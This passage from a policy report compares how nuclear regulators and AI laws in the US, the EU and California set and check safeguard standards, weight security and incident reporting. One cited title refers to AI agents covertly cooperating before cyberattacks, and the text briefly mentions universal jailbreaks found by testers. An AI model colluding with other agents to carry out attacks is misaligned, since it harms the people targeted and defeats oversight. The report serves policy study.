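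Other conditions would be easier to check. An inspector can try to copy more data than the limit allows from the computers that hold the weights, or try to use an expired key. Testers could run a mock attack through an ordinary account and time how long the company takes to close the account. For the remaining conditions, a developer could submit a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in 2025. A safety case can combine evidence such as tests, monitoring and the speed of repairs, but a regulator has to judge whether the argument is good instead of comparing one number with another.

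*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a recent American proposal, takes a different lesson from nuclear regulation. The government would sort AI systems into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and specify the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. A developer would comply by installing the safeguards for its model's level, so nobody would have to certify a leak rate. But a list of safeguards can go out of date, and two companies can install the same kind of classifier with very different results. The examiners would therefore need the power to test the safeguards as well as confirm that they exist.

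### What the law requires now

No US federal law limits how often an AI model's safeguards may fail. An executive order of 2 June 2026 addresses AI security, and in October the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes this as a step towards self-regulation, but the commitment is voluntary. Anthropic has separately promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The White House also has a framework for evaluating what advanced models can do, but it decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Outsiders therefore cannot check a model against the framework the way they can check a reactor against Part 100.

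The European Union and California do impose legal duties. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it |
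| Security | Protect the model and its computers adequately | Explain in the plan how the company secures unreleased weights |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Neither law gives a figure for how well safeguards must work. The developer largely decides what level of risk is acceptable and explains its decision. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, wrote an example risk plan for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code. In it, the developer identifies its risks, analyses them and judges whether to accept them. A reactor applicant also does its own analysis, but must compare the result with a dose limit set by the NRC. If applicants set their own limits, each could pick one that its site already met.

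AI companies' published plans vary in how much they commit to. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the plans sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. A regulator can penalise a company for breaking a specific promise, but would struggle to show that it had broken a vague one.

The reporting duties also differ from the nuclear ones. If a containment leaks more than its limit in a test, the operator has to assess whether it must notify the NRC, even though no accident has happened and nobody has received a radiation dose. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. A developer whose testers find a universal jailbreak before any criminal does would generally have no duty under that law to tell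 the state.
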